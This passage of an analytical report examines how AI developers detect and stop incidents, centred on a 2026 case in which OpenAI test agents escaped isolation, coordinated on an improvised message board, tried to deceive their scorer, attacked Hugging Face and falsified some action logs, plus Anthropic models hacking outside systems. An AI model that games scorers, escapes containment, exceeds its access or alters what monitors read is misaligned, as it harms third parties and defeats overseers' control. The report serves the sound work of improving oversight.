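Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes the essay at length in his newsletter thezvi, goes further. He argues that people determined to get round a rule will always find a way, so laws and safety plans are hopeless without a strong safety culture and respect for the spirit of the rules. Robinson does not draw this conclusion. He wants people to look deeper than particular rules or laws, but he told NPR that government could make redundancy an expectation, and Talking Points Memo's *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff* summarises him as saying in another interview that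 regulation is required. Mowshowitz, too, wants rules and laws as well as culture. He credits Anthropic with considerable effort on its culture but finds its appreciation of the dangers inadequate, and he thinks the culture Robinson wants would still fall short for AI systems much more capable than people.

OpenAI answered that it was making sure its models did not outgrow its ability to manage and secure them, and that it pauses training or holds models back when necessary. Joshua Achiam, who works at OpenAI, called the core of the criticism substantial and correct. Another critic, Miles Brundage, regretted having helped to spread the idea of iterative deployment. He accepted that some things can only be learned from use, but objected to companies releasing products with flaws they already know about, which speeds up shipping but not learning. Another OpenAI employee, who posts as roon,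 replied that the practice had been a success, and that if frontier AI had become too dangerous to scale much further, the industry would have learned this by deploying it. Brundage answered that people mean very different things by the term, and that what he regretted was the licence it gave to sloppiness.

Robinson's testimony is good evidence of how a well-placed employee saw the company, but weaker evidence of what would happen during a particular incident, because he wrote about safety and did not run the response. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* reports that he cites an attack by OpenAI's agents on another company in July and a later case in which a "kill switch" failed to stop an agent. Poor engineering could cause both, even in a company with an excellent culture. It would also be circular to judge a company's culture by whether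 its rules are kept, and then use that culture to explain why they are kept or broken. An independent sign would be better, such as how many false alarms staff raise and what happens afterwards to the people who raise them.

Robinson's and Perrow's arguments are hard to reconcile, because Robinson wants AI companies to run like nuclear plants, with layers of redundancy, and Perrow used nuclear plants to show how layers of redundancy fail. Robinson's other model, aviation, may partly resolve this conflict, since engineers get feedback from an enormous number of flights and so discover which checks are truly independent. AI developers get this kind of feedback about everyday misuse but almost none about loss of control, so Clarke's and Perrow's doubts both apply there.

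### What a written duty is good for

The best reply to these critics is that other people can hold a company to a written duty, whatever its managers intended. An engineer who thinks a launch should wait can point to a clause instead of a private worry. An auditor can check whether a deputy answered the phone within 15 minutes, but would struggle to check whether the company cares about safety. A court or regulator can compare what the company did with what it promised, and California's Senate Bill 53 lets the state penalise a large developer that does not follow its own published framework.

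One of Clarke's own cases supports this reply. The Long Island Lighting Company needed an evacuation plan before it could open its nuclear plant at Shoreham, near New York. The county refused to take part because it had concluded that evacuation would not work, so the company wrote a plan in which its own employees would direct traffic. A state court ruled in 1985 that they had no authority to do this, and the plant never entered commercial service. Clarke had good reason to call the plan a fantasy. But because the company had to put its assumptions in writing, its opponents could attack them one by one, and had much more to attack than an unwritten understanding would have given them.

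How much a duty achieves depends on its wording. Nobody can enforce a promise to "respond promptly and appropriately", whereas the invented developer's 15-minute rule is specific enough to check whether the shift lead took over on time. But specific promises also create legal risk, so a company's lawyers have a reason to prefer vague ones. A company can also withdraw a voluntary promise, as Anthropic did in February 2026 with its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards.

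The other limit is that a court rules months or years after the event, which is too late to help if nobody can undo the catastrophe. The prospect of a lawsuit may still change how managers act beforehand, but only if they expect someone to find out what they did.

### Crises that cross organisations

Mengesha (2026) argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that society would still be badly prepared even if every developer wrote specific duties and kept them. His concern is robustness, meaning whether policies and institutions keep working when their assumptions fail, when warning signs are ambiguous, or when conditions change in ways developers did not expect.

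Mengesha credits the developers with clear internal triggers and named decision-makers, but these govern choices inside one organisation, above all whether to release a model, and deal with each kind of hazard separately. In one of his scenarios, the effects of a cyberattack spread until they compromise safety procedures in biological laboratories. The developer's security team would see misuse of a model, the laboratory would see a software fault, and the cloud provider would see an unusual customer. Each could follow its own plan correctly without anyone recognising the combination, because no plan has a trigger for it. In another scenario, a model copies itself out of the developer's control but fails to improve itself, so nobody knows how much danger it poses.

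He still considers prevention the best investment against existential risk and does not want less of it. But he argues that even very reliable prevention fails if it faces enough attempts. If a safeguard works 99 times out of 100 and faces 100 independent serious attempts, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent.

Mengesha argues that companies underinvest in shared preparation because the benefits go to everyone while the costs fall on whoever slows down or pays for standby capacity. Vague plans also leave a company more room to bargain with regulators and competitors, and companies don't know what the others will do. Mengesha cites experiments by Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg in which players had to pool enough money to avert a simulated climate catastrophe. When players didn't know how much was enough, cooperation collapsed, even though they understood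 the stakes. A laboratory game is very different from a dispute between technology companies, but the mechanism is plausible in both.

His remedy is a Scenario Response Registry, run by a public authority. An independent panel with rotating members would choose the scenarios. Developers, cloud providers, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would each file an if-then plan, giving the threshold at which they would act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The authority would compare the plans, look for gaps and overlaps, and suggest changes. Only the participants would see the sensitive details. A company with a good plan could receive lighter regulation, public computing resources or eligibility for government contracts. It might also have to post a bond, which it would lose if it failed to act when its own threshold was reached.

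Parts of this have precedents. The International Health Regulations require states to report certain outbreaks within a set time, and the international scale for nuclear events provides a common way to describe how severe an accident is. Mengesha thinks worldwide agreement on AI is unrealistic for now, so he would begin with national registries, bilateral agreements or groups of laboratories, provided their procedures are compatible. The minimum version needs a set of scenarios, willing participants, a body to review the plans, and regular tabletop exercises, in which people talk through their decisions in an invented incident.

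He suggests that transparency may be enough to improve coordination substantially, even without legal commitments. That depends on why companies fail to coordinate, which a small example makes clearer. Criminals are using two developers' models, and if one developer withdraws its model they will simply move to the other. Withdrawal costs each developer $4 million, and each gains $10 million if both withdraw and the misuse ends. If *p* is the chance that the rival will also withdraw, a developer should withdraw when

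*p* × $10 million > $4 million

that is, when *p* is above 40 per cent. A developer that puts the chance at 30 per cent keeps its model running. If the rival has filed a credible plan and the chance rises to 60 per cent, it withdraws. Here the registry solves the problem by sharing information alone.

Now suppose that a developer which stays online while its rival is offline wins $7 million of the rival's business. Even a developer certain that its rival will withdraw makes $7 million by staying online and $6 million by withdrawing too. Knowing the rival's plan no longer helps, and might even encourage the developer to stay online. A bond of more than $1 million would make withdrawing the better choice again, as long as the developer was sure the rival would also withdraw. So where competition is the obstacle, the bonds matter far more than the exchange of plans, but they are also the part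 companies would resist most.

Mengesha acknowledges that the registry itself could fail. The panel could choose the wrong scenarios, companies or officials could capture the process, and organisations could file detailed responses that they have neither the capacity nor the intention to carry out. He also fears that participants might mistake a filed plan for preparation. This is Clarke's objection to fantasy documents, and it still applies when a public authority collects them. The exercises and bonds are Mengesha's best protection against this problem, since both impose consequences for a plan that doesn't work.

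### Harms that nobody stopped

While Mengesha looks for organisations that could act together, the legal scholar Oren Perez asks whether anybody can stop a harmful system at all. In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) examined some 1,400 incidents of AI harm. Two language models from different laboratories coded them independently, under rules he had fixed in advance. He kept 1,213 incidents, and in roughly 80 per cent of them (about 970) nothing stopped the system.

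The figure needs careful reading because some harms are over as soon as they happen, so no stop could have prevented them, and others ended without anyone intervening. The cases in which a stop was possible but did not occur are more useful. Informational, economic and societal harms mostly continued for lack of a legal or institutional means of stopping them, such as an authority with the power to act. For physical harms and for agents, the technical means was mostly missing. If that pattern is right, a better off-switch would do little about a system that spreads false financial advice, while a machine that nobody can halt needs a technical fix more than a new regulator.

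Perez describes stopping as an institutional practice with four elements: what can be interrupted, who may interrupt it, what evidence justifies doing so, and whose knowledge counts. He shows that this practice can fail even in the simplest case. In February 2026 a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston and was caught in the steps. Riders passed him for more than 20 minutes. The danger was visible, the stop button was marked and anyone was allowed to press it, but nobody did until a transit employee arrived. The man died ten days later. The case is unusual, and Perez cites research showing that bystanders intervene in nine out of ten public conflicts, but it shows that authority and a working button are not enough to ensure that someone acts.

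Each of the four elements is harder with agents. Control is divided among the developer, the cloud provider and the customer, so a stop in one place may leave the activity running elsewhere, and the system might work around an attempt to stop it. Perez surveyed 40 legal and policy instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam, and found that only seven had binding requirements to be able to stop a system. None gave a complete account of how organisations should coordinate a stop, what they must preserve, or when the system may run again. The Fable 5 episode shows why terms for restarting matter, because the parties had to negotiate them as they went along. Access came back in stages, after Anthropic had added a safeguard against the weakness that worried the government.

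He proposes two layers of reform. The first would make dangerous systems stoppable through a duty to maintain the ability to stop an agent at every place where someone could halt it, an emergency power to order interruption at the level of infrastructure such as cloud computing, and enforceable access to evidence for regulators and independent evaluators. The second would prepare for cases where the stop fails, using redundancy and fallbacks that need no AI.

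### A minimum service, and one state's plan

If organisations had a duty to keep an AI-independent fallback, each would have to define the minimum service it must provide without any AI, and show that it can provide it. A second model may not be enough, because one cause can affect several developers. Perez notes that in June, when the US government's order made Fable 5 and Mythos 5 unavailable, OpenAI also delayed a new model at the government's request.

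The invented hospital illustrates what such a duty could require. Suppose that 24 patients an hour reach its emergency department. With the assistant, three nurses can assess them all. Using paper, each nurse can assess six an hour, for a total of 18, so the queue grows by six patients an hour. Staff consider a queue of six unsafe, so they can manage for 60 minutes. A fourth nurse raises the capacity to 24 and stops the queue from growing. The hospital's minimum service is therefore 24 paper assessments an hour for as long as necessary, which requires one extra trained nurse on every shift. With three shifts a day, a withdrawal of nineteen days would take 57 additional nurse shifts.

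This kind of preparation has a great advantage over everything else in this section, because it works even if nobody knows what went wrong, who was responsible or whether the developer behaved well. It is also expensive, because the hospital bought the assistant partly to need fewer nurses, and nurses who use it every day will gradually get slower at working on paper. A duty to provide a minimum service makes most sense where people would be in danger without it, and much less sense for a company that uses AI to write advertisements.

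No single hospital can arrange this for a whole country, so the state has a role. China's government revised its general national emergency plan in February 2025 and included AI security incidents among the emergencies it covers. The general plan sits above more specific plans for particular emergencies, ministries and regions. It is part of the four-phase system that Zhang and colleagues describe, and the Chinese guidelines of September 2025 supply some of the detail for generative AI services.

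This approach is attractive because it starts with officials who already have authority over hospitals, telephone networks and police, and who coordinate them in floods and epidemics. The coordinator whose absence Mengesha describes is therefore in place on the first day. But including AI in a national plan shows only that officials have recognised it as a category of risk. They still need to know which model is involved, whom to call at the developer and what will stop working if the model goes offline. Clarke's criticism also applies to governments, since officials wrote some of the least believable plans in his book, the ones for life after a nuclear war.

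### Who can act within minutes

Defenders of company-based arrangements reply that only the developer can act fast enough. In June the government ordered Anthropic to take Fable 5 down, and Perez cites an Axios report that the company had 90 minutes to do it. No ministry could have done that itself. Consulting other organisations also takes time. The invented developer lost 15 minutes waiting for two people in its own company to answer the phone. If it had needed consent from four organisations in turn, with the same wait for each, the criminals would have had another hour.

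This is a strong argument for leaving the switch with the developer, but events in July showed that the developer is not always the fastest to act. During an internal security test of some 1,200 OpenAI agents, about 700 attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it without knowing where it came from. OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later, according to Perez. Hugging Face could protect its own systems quickly, but only OpenAI could stop the agents at their source, and it first had to learn that they were its own. The delay might have been shorter if the two companies had had a way to compare what they were seeing, which is the sort of arrangement Mengesha wants.

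The speed argument also concerns who carries out a decision, which is separate from who writes the rules for it. Perez recalls that in 1893 Congress required interstate railroads to fit continuous brakes so that the engineer could control the train's speed. Similarly, a public authority could set a trigger months in advance and require the developer to act on it within minutes. Officials would need to practise their own part, as some have in exercises run by the research organisation RAND, but they would not have to be awake at 02.50 for the developer to act.

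Outside rules also have a drawback. The further the people who write a trigger are from the system, the more likely the trigger is to suit it badly, and a developer that must follow a bad trigger will withdraw models needlessly or too late. Perrow's dilemma about central instructions and local judgement applies even more strongly to a regulator than to a head office.

### What would have to be true

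If a developer's internal arrangements exist largely on paper, staff would behave in an emergency much as they would have without them. One would expect to find people explaining away triggers that have been reached, drills that succeed only when everyone knows the date in advance, and duty officers who have the authority to stop a model but would never dare to use it. Employees, auditors and courts would also have to be unable to change this, because the duties are too vague, the evidence stays inside the company, or managers can rewrite a promise before anyone enforces it. Evidence that a few companies had stopped a model promptly, at a real cost and without an order, would count heavily against the claim.

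Perrow's version depends on a more specific claim, that safeguards start or worsen accidents often enough to outweigh the ones they prevent. For AI, researchers could begin to check this by counting the incidents that a filter, monitor or automatic switch helped cause and comparing them with those that such a device ended. The result would probably differ between chatbots and groups of agents.

The company is the wrong unit only if severe incidents usually require several organisations to act, and if knowing one another's plans changes what those organisations do. Perez's 80 per cent does not establish either condition, since a harm can go unstopped within a single company. The Hugging Face attack fits the first condition better, but it is one case. Testing the second would require a trial in which some organisations exchange their if-then plans before an exercise, others do not, and observers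 compare how long each group takes to contain the same failure.

If both criticisms are right, a registry would mostly contain promises that nobody can carry out. The money would then be better spent on measures that depend less on promises, such as fewer connections between AI systems and essential services and enough trained people to run those services by hand.

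## Do warnings lead to a decision to stop?

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is the best-documented case so far in which staff at a frontier developer received warnings about their own agents and had to decide whether to stop them. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known software weakness into a working attack. OpenAI ran the test without the safeguards its customers' models have, to measure the models' full capabilities. It relied on a closed environment to keep the agents off the internet. Stopping the test would have delayed the research, but no customer would have noticed.

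Nearly everything outsiders know about OpenAI's decisions comes from the technical report it published on 26 August. The report gives many event times to the minute but very little information about the people who made the decisions.

### The warnings before the attack

On 12 May an agent that lacked a file for its task left a note on a shared service asking other agents for it. OpenAI had provided the service for a different purpose. More notes followed and became an improvised message board. By 26 May agents had also reached the internet from an environment that should have prevented it. Around that time an internal team saw both behaviours. Metz and Stone write in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that OpenAI knew of the internet access from late May, though it may be more accurate to say that one team knew. OpenAI doesn't identify the team, mention anyone the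 team reported to, or describe any rule that required the team to report.

The next warning came on Saturday 27 June, when a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity in the research environment. The on-call responders investigated and traced it to ExploitGym agents that were using the message board and moving around the internal network. They advised that there was no need to stop the test.

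Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* says the on-call staff "determined" this, and The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* says they "decided" it. OpenAI itself wrote "advised", which leaves open whether the responders could have stopped the test themselves or were advising someone who could. OpenAI mentions no threshold that they applied. Their reasons are also unknown, because the company published essentially none of its employees' reasoning, as Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*. The responders also seem to have missed that agents had gained administrator rights over the shared service the day before. OpenAI found evidence of this only on 5 July.

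Staff stopped the agents only after an outage. Late on 4 July the agents' activity overloaded the shared service and it went down. At 19.50 UTC the next day, responders who were restoring it noticed unusual activity and opened a security incident. They took the service offline, kept its storage as evidence and revoked the agents' credentials. A rebuilt version was running by 01.16 on 6 July, less than five and a half hours after they opened the incident. Staff were able to interrupt the agents quickly, yet they had confirmed unauthorised behaviour eight days before this incident without interrupting them. They seem to have acted on 5 July because the service had failed.

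Even then, the leaders responsible for incident response did not realise that the message board existed or why it mattered. The responders closed the weaknesses they had found, and the cyber tests resumed on 7 July. OpenAI does not describe any condition that the agents' behaviour had to meet before the tests resumed. Agents were on the internet again at 00.06 UTC on 8 July, and they had a new message board by the end of that day.

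### The attack, and who recognised it

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs the next five days from more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 records of agents' work. More than 50 agents joined the new board within a few hours. Many had tasks that could not be solved as intended, and they looked for a way to deceive the automated scorer instead. On Saturday 11 July, the search for information about the scorer turned into an attack on Hugging Face, and by that afternoon the vast majority of the agents then using the board were taking part. They ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

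Nobody at OpenAI stopped the attack, because nobody there knew about it. Forlini (2026) concludes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI's monitoring was inadequate and failed to alert the researchers running the test. Activity fell early on 12 July, when many of the agents' runs ended at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues don't know why, and OpenAI does not claim to have intervened.

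Hugging Face's security team cut the agents' network access on Monday 13 July, and the last recorded action came at 14.14 UTC, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. By OpenAI's timeline, the agents had first extracted confidential information from a Hugging Face server at 04.38 on Saturday, almost 58 hours earlier. The delay was in getting a warning to a person. The team had the authority to cut the connection and used it without waiting to learn who was responsible.

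Accounts differ on why the response to the Hugging Face intrusion was slow. Hugging Face uses language models to sort security signals, and its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that combining those signals exposed the intrusion. noze reports that several tools had produced signals but that nobody combined them during the attack or raised their priority as they should have. Anzenna, a security vendor, thinks the system combined the signals correctly but never paged anyone. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend contributed to the delay.

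On 16 July Hugging Face announced the attack and said it did not know which model had carried it out. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates this contact to 16 July. Neither company had yet realized that agents launched by OpenAI had carried out the attack.

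OpenAI discovered its agents' attack on Hugging Face almost by chance. On Sunday 19 July, its monitoring tool raised an alert about agents attacking OpenAI's own research systems, which was separate from the attack on Hugging Face. While investigating, responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and on 20 July they asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials after the intrusion, and had found the address of OpenAI's shared service during its own investigation. A week after Hugging Face had shut the agents out, OpenAI concluded that they were probably responsible for the intrusion, and it disclosed this publicly on 21 July. If the agents had not also attacked OpenAI's own systems, the company might have taken much longer to find out.

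The alert of 19 July led to a stop, but not quickly. It came at 12.03 UTC, about five in the morning in San Francisco, and responders began shutting down the test at 17.37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. By 23 July staff reported that every job using the main model's family was off, but on 29 July they found another version and had to shut that down too. Stopping a model therefore requires a list of where it is running as well as full authority to stop it.

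### What the reviewers concluded

OpenAI writes in the technical report that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* quotes the company as writing "should have". The report's wording concedes that an earlier response was possible, but not that anyone was at fault. OpenAI is still reviewing how it responds to this kind of incident.

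The security experts whom IANS consulted were harsher. Jake Williams called it "nothing short of negligence" that OpenAI knew its agents were exploiting the shared service and still did not add enough monitoring to catch them doing it again. His criticism applies even more strongly to 5 July than to 27 June, because by 6 July responders had proof of a serious compromise and a rebuilt system, which gave them a reason and an opportunity to add monitoring. However, Williams was judging from the published timeline and had no inside knowledge of the responders' reasons.

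Wijk and colleagues had far better access. The three of them, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and spoke with nine researchers in some depth. But they had agreed to seven questions about the agents' behaviour, and how well OpenAI's safeguards and investigation worked was outside their scope. Almost all the records they read date from 7 July or later. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their text, though they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. They also say that they did not want to discourage developers from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of their editorial choices.

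As a result, no independent reviewer has examined the decision of 27 June. METR now wants outside experts to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with the ability to run the models involved and study their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. That access would explain the agents' behaviour, but explaining the decision would also require interviews with the responders, along with their notes and the instructions they were given.

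### What the responders could have known

Different teams saw the warning signs in May and June, before the Hugging Face incident. By 27 June, the responders had established that agents meant to be isolated were communicating and moving around the internal network. Another team had known for a month that agents could get onto the internet, but nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the responders had heard about this. If they had, they would have known that the agents could coordinate and that the environment did not reliably contain them, which together make a good case for stopping.

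OpenAI could also have found traces of the administrator access in its own systems. It could have foreseen that many agents would look for another way to pass, because ExploitGym's creators had estimated that about 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs could not be exploited in the intended way.

OpenAI learned only from its investigation that training had sometimes rewarded agents for tampering with their surroundings, and that the model mainly responsible had done this more as training went on. It also found that 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board came from the 22 per cent that no model had ever solved. Above all, nobody on 27 June had seen a group of agents attack another company without permission, and OpenAI calls this the first known case. A responder might reasonably have thought the alert had an innocent explanation, since the agents had been told to hack.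 This is a guess, but it would explain why a confirmed finding caused so little alarm.

OpenAI also claims that its current monitoring, which reads the agents' written reasoning, would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, since the agents wrote quite openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI made the claim after studying this incident, and it doesn't disclose how many false alarms the monitoring produces. Without that figure, readers can't tell how well the monitoring distinguishes attacks from ordinary agent activity.

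### Why people on call dismiss alerts

The number of false alarms matters because a pause has a cost every time. Suppose that a pause costs 1 unit and a missed incident costs 500. Pausing pays when

chance that the alert is a real incident × 500 > 1

that is, when the chance exceeds 0.2 per cent. Now suppose that 5 alerts in 10,000 are real, a chance of 0.05 per cent. Ignoring an average alert then has an expected cost of 0.25 units, a quarter of the cost of pausing. A responder who dismisses it is making the better bet and will turn out to be right 9,995 times in 10,000. Anyone who has dismissed several hundred alerts without consequences will find the next one easy to dismiss too.

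A second signal has to raise the chance about fourfold before a pause is worthwhile, so it must be at least four times as common in real incidents as in false alarms. Take one that appears in 80 per cent of real incidents and 10 per cent of false alarms. An alert with this signal has a 0.4 per cent chance of being real. Over 10,000 alerts, and assuming that a pause prevents the whole loss, three policies compare as follows:

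| Policy | Pauses | Incidents missed | Total cost in units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dismiss every alert | 0 | 5 | 2,500 |
| Pause for every alert | 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 |
| Pause when the second signal is present | about 1,000 | 1 | about 1,500 |

The third policy is the cheapest, but staff who follow it will pause about 250 times for every incident they catch. They will seem almost always wrong to the colleagues whose work they interrupt.

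The person on call may also weigh needless pauses and missed incidents differently from the company. Complaints about a needless pause reach the responder the same day, while most of the damage from a missed incident may fall on strangers, as it did in July. A responder who counts a missed incident as a loss of 50 units instead of 500 will pause only if the chance of an incident is at least 2 per cent, and so will dismiss even the alerts that carry the second signal. An advance trigger can correct this, because senior managers choose the figures on a quiet day and the responder only has to check whether the condition is met. Nobody can then fairly blame the responder for the 249 unnecessary pauses.

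This explains why people dismiss raw alerts, but it is a poor excuse for not pausing on 27 June. The responders had investigated that alert and found real unauthorised behaviour, so the 5-in-10,000 rate no longer applied. It was still uncertain whether the behaviour would lead to serious harm. Pausing would also have caused unusually little disruption. If the loss from stopping an internal test is a tenth of a unit, the threshold falls to 0.02 per cent, and even an average raw alert justifies stopping.

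A trigger can also specify what happens when the evidence is inconclusive. OpenAI has since adopted a rule that the teams it pages are expected to pause the activity if they cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Under this rule, the test should have stopped on 27 June, because the responders had shown that the alert was real. On 19 July, a team paged at 12.03 would have paused the test at about 12.33, more than two hours before the agents read the 956 secrets.

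A rule that waits for a second signal works only if the person applying it can see the first, and on 27 June the first had been with a different team for a month. Repeated alerts can also mislead if they all have the same harmless cause. Someone also has to describe the triggering behaviour in advance. A rule about intruders might not cover agents that the company launched itself. A rule about any agent reaching something outside its assignment would have applied in May, but it would probably go off constantly in a test with tens of thousands of agents.

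A trigger for stopping also doesn't determine when to restart. OpenAI stopped on 5 July, but the agents were back on the internet within about a day of the restart. Stopping on 27 June would have given responders two weeks before the attack, but the result might have been much the same if they had used that time only to fix the weaknesses they knew about.

### The Medicare portal

In another OpenAI incident from the same summer, the warning came late. On 18 June, an OpenAI system accessed a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The company learned of this in August and reported it to the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the event.

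Those 84 days consist of two delays with different causes. The first lasted at least 44 days, until OpenAI found out. A stop rule could not have helped then because nobody had an alert to apply it to. Better monitoring might have shortened this delay, and so might a thorough search of past activity after the alert of 27 June, only nine days after the access. The second delay, when somebody at OpenAI had the information but the government did not, lasted between 10 and 40 days, depending on when in August the company found out.

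OpenAI told Hugging Face on the same day it understood what had happened, much faster than in the Medicare case. But it was already in contact with Hugging Face about the credentials, and the attack was already public. OpenAI may have needed time to establish what its system had done in the Medicare portal. It could still have sent a preliminary notice before it had finished, which would have let the Australian authorities examine their own records while the evidence was more recent.

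A deadline for notification is easier to write than a trigger for stopping, since it needs no estimate of probability, but it must cover the right systems. The Next Web points out that the European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents without undue delay, but only for models on the market. An internal research model carried out most of the Hugging Face attack, while GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, accounted for roughly 5 per cent of the agents involved, so it is unclear how the duty applies. A company can avoid this gap in its own plan by counting the deadline from when staff learn that any of its models, for sale or not, has entered someone else's systems.

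### Missing, unused or useless

People who see a missing structure in the Hugging Face case can point to OpenAI's remedies. The company already had on-call responders, a plan for AI safety incidents, an advisory group and a board committee. It is now adding triggers for misaligned behaviour to the plan, naming the teams that must take part in a response, and clarifying who may pause a system or approve its return. These changes would be unlikely if those points had already been clear in June. The leaders' ignorance in July also fits this reading, as does the silence about who received the May observation.

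A competing interpretation is that OpenAI had enough structure and its staff did not use it. The monitoring tool worked on 27 June, the right people investigated, and their findings were correct but incomplete. Eight days later, responders showed they could take a system offline within hours. If this is right, another clause in the plan would have changed little, and the cause may be closer to the culture of fixing problems later that Robinson criticised. But nobody outside OpenAI knows what authority the responders had on 27 June. If they could only advise, the structure was deficient.

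The third possibility is that no structure would have caught the failure. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) cites researchers who warn that better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. METR has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, left test environments or faked results, and Anthropic and Meta disclosed after July that their own models had hacked real systems during tests. This is good evidence that some agents will escape, but much weaker evidence that nobody could have noticed and stopped the agents in this case. OpenAI's staff noticed them in May, in June and on 5 July, and Hugging Face shut them out. The agents mostly tried to deceive an automated scorer and made very little effort to hide from people.

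Wijk and colleagues found that about 7 per cent of the agents had falsified entries in the records of their own actions. Every case they found was a small, obvious test, though they could not rule out subtler ones. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its monitors see, which is hard to reconcile with the falsified entries in the transcripts it gave the investigators. If later agents can reliably alter what a monitor reads, even a perfect stop rule could fail because responders would never receive the alert that triggers it.

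The missing structure is the best-supported explanation for the events of June and July, mainly because the May observation apparently never reached the people who needed it. How much the responders are to blame depends on their instructions on 27 June. If they had been told to escalate any unauthorised communication between agents, they failed to use a structure that existed, but if the instructions covered only human intruders, they may have done exactly what OpenAI had asked.

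## Do access controls hold when they are needed?

The decision of 27 June would have mattered much less if OpenAI's agents had been unable to reach the internet. Access controls are attractive because, once set, they limit the damage without anyone having to interpret an alert. But a control that has stopped working often looks just like one that works, because most of the time nobody is testing it. Several controls at Anthropic failed unnoticed in 2025 and 2026, one of them for eleven months.

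### Users, connections and exemptions

A developer can limit who uses a model, what the model can access, and which staff can change those limits or grant exemptions.

Developers who limit access to a new model usually release it in stages. They give it to a small group first, then admit more people or relax the safeguards as they learn how people use it. OpenAI did this with the cyber features of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. It had classed Astra as its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework, and Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the full capabilities. Other customers received a version that refuses advanced cyber requests, starting with selected organisations on 3 September. In its announcement, OpenAI promised wider access and less restrictive safeguards later, through its Daybreak programme.

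A developer can also separate users more permanently. Anthropic did this with Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and again in September with their successors, which its *System Card* (2026) describes as one model in two forms.

Developers can easily test a limit on who can use a model by trying to open the restricted version from an ordinary account. It is harder to tell from one stage of a release whether the next will be safe. If one user in 10,000 would find a certain way to misuse the model, a first group of 500 has only about a 5 per cent chance of including one, and less if the developer chose the group for its trustworthiness. A first stage without incidents is therefore decent evidence about faults that most users would run into, but weak evidence about rare misuse. Developers also have to build the limit before they need it. In June Anthropic had no way to separate its users by nationality, so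 it had to disable Fable 5 for everyone.

The guiding principle for the model's own connections is least privilege. A person or program gets only the access its current task requires and loses it when the task ends. A model taking a hacking test normally needs only a connection to the software that runs it. Engineers can check this before the test by trying to reach the internet from a machine inside the environment and listing the passwords and tools that a program there could use. Anthropic applied the principle to its own systems in a company-wide security effort that began in early April 2026. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it cut the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to model weights or customer data, and set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default.

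Someone also has to decide who may change these limits. Under separation of duties, the person who makes a sensitive change cannot also approve it. This matters most for exemptions. Developers have to grant some because testers need to see what a model can do without its filters. Anthropic's plan for its classifiers, the programs that block dangerous requests and answers as they occur, explicitly allows some users to reach models without them. An auditor can check an exemption by asking who owns it, who approved it, which accounts it covers and when it expires.

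Exemptions that nobody tracks can spread. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) recounts a case that Anthropic disclosed in August. An employee whose AI use was not monitored gave an agent an open-ended task that involved starting more agents on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of old instructions, those agents also ran unmonitored and without asking for permission. Staff noticed only when the agent deleted other jobs on the cluster, apparently by accident. Anthropic says it is trying to improve its monitoring, which still doesn't cover every employee or every use of such clusters.

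### An open connection in a partner's tests

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations during tests of the models' hacking skills. The security company Irregular had built the test environments. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the model's instructions stated that it had no internet access. The machines were online because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, and neither knew they were connected.

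The problem was easy to find once Anthropic looked. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic began to review its own test records on Thursday 23 July, stopped all its cyber tests the same day, and had identified the three incidents by the next day. It notified Irregular and the affected organisations on Monday 27 July. It reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything. The earliest incident in the announcement dated from April, about three months before.

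The true delay was longer, because Anthropic's later assessment adds a fourth incident, from January, in a test by the same partner. The July review had relied on an automated search that missed a set of records, which staff found in August while collecting material for METR. The oldest incident therefore went unnoticed for about seven months. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million records, had Claude read the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else as serious. That is reassuring, but Anthropic was using its own model to check its own records. METR has since agreed to investigate independently, with access to Anthropic's employees and to records from outside the period of the incidents.

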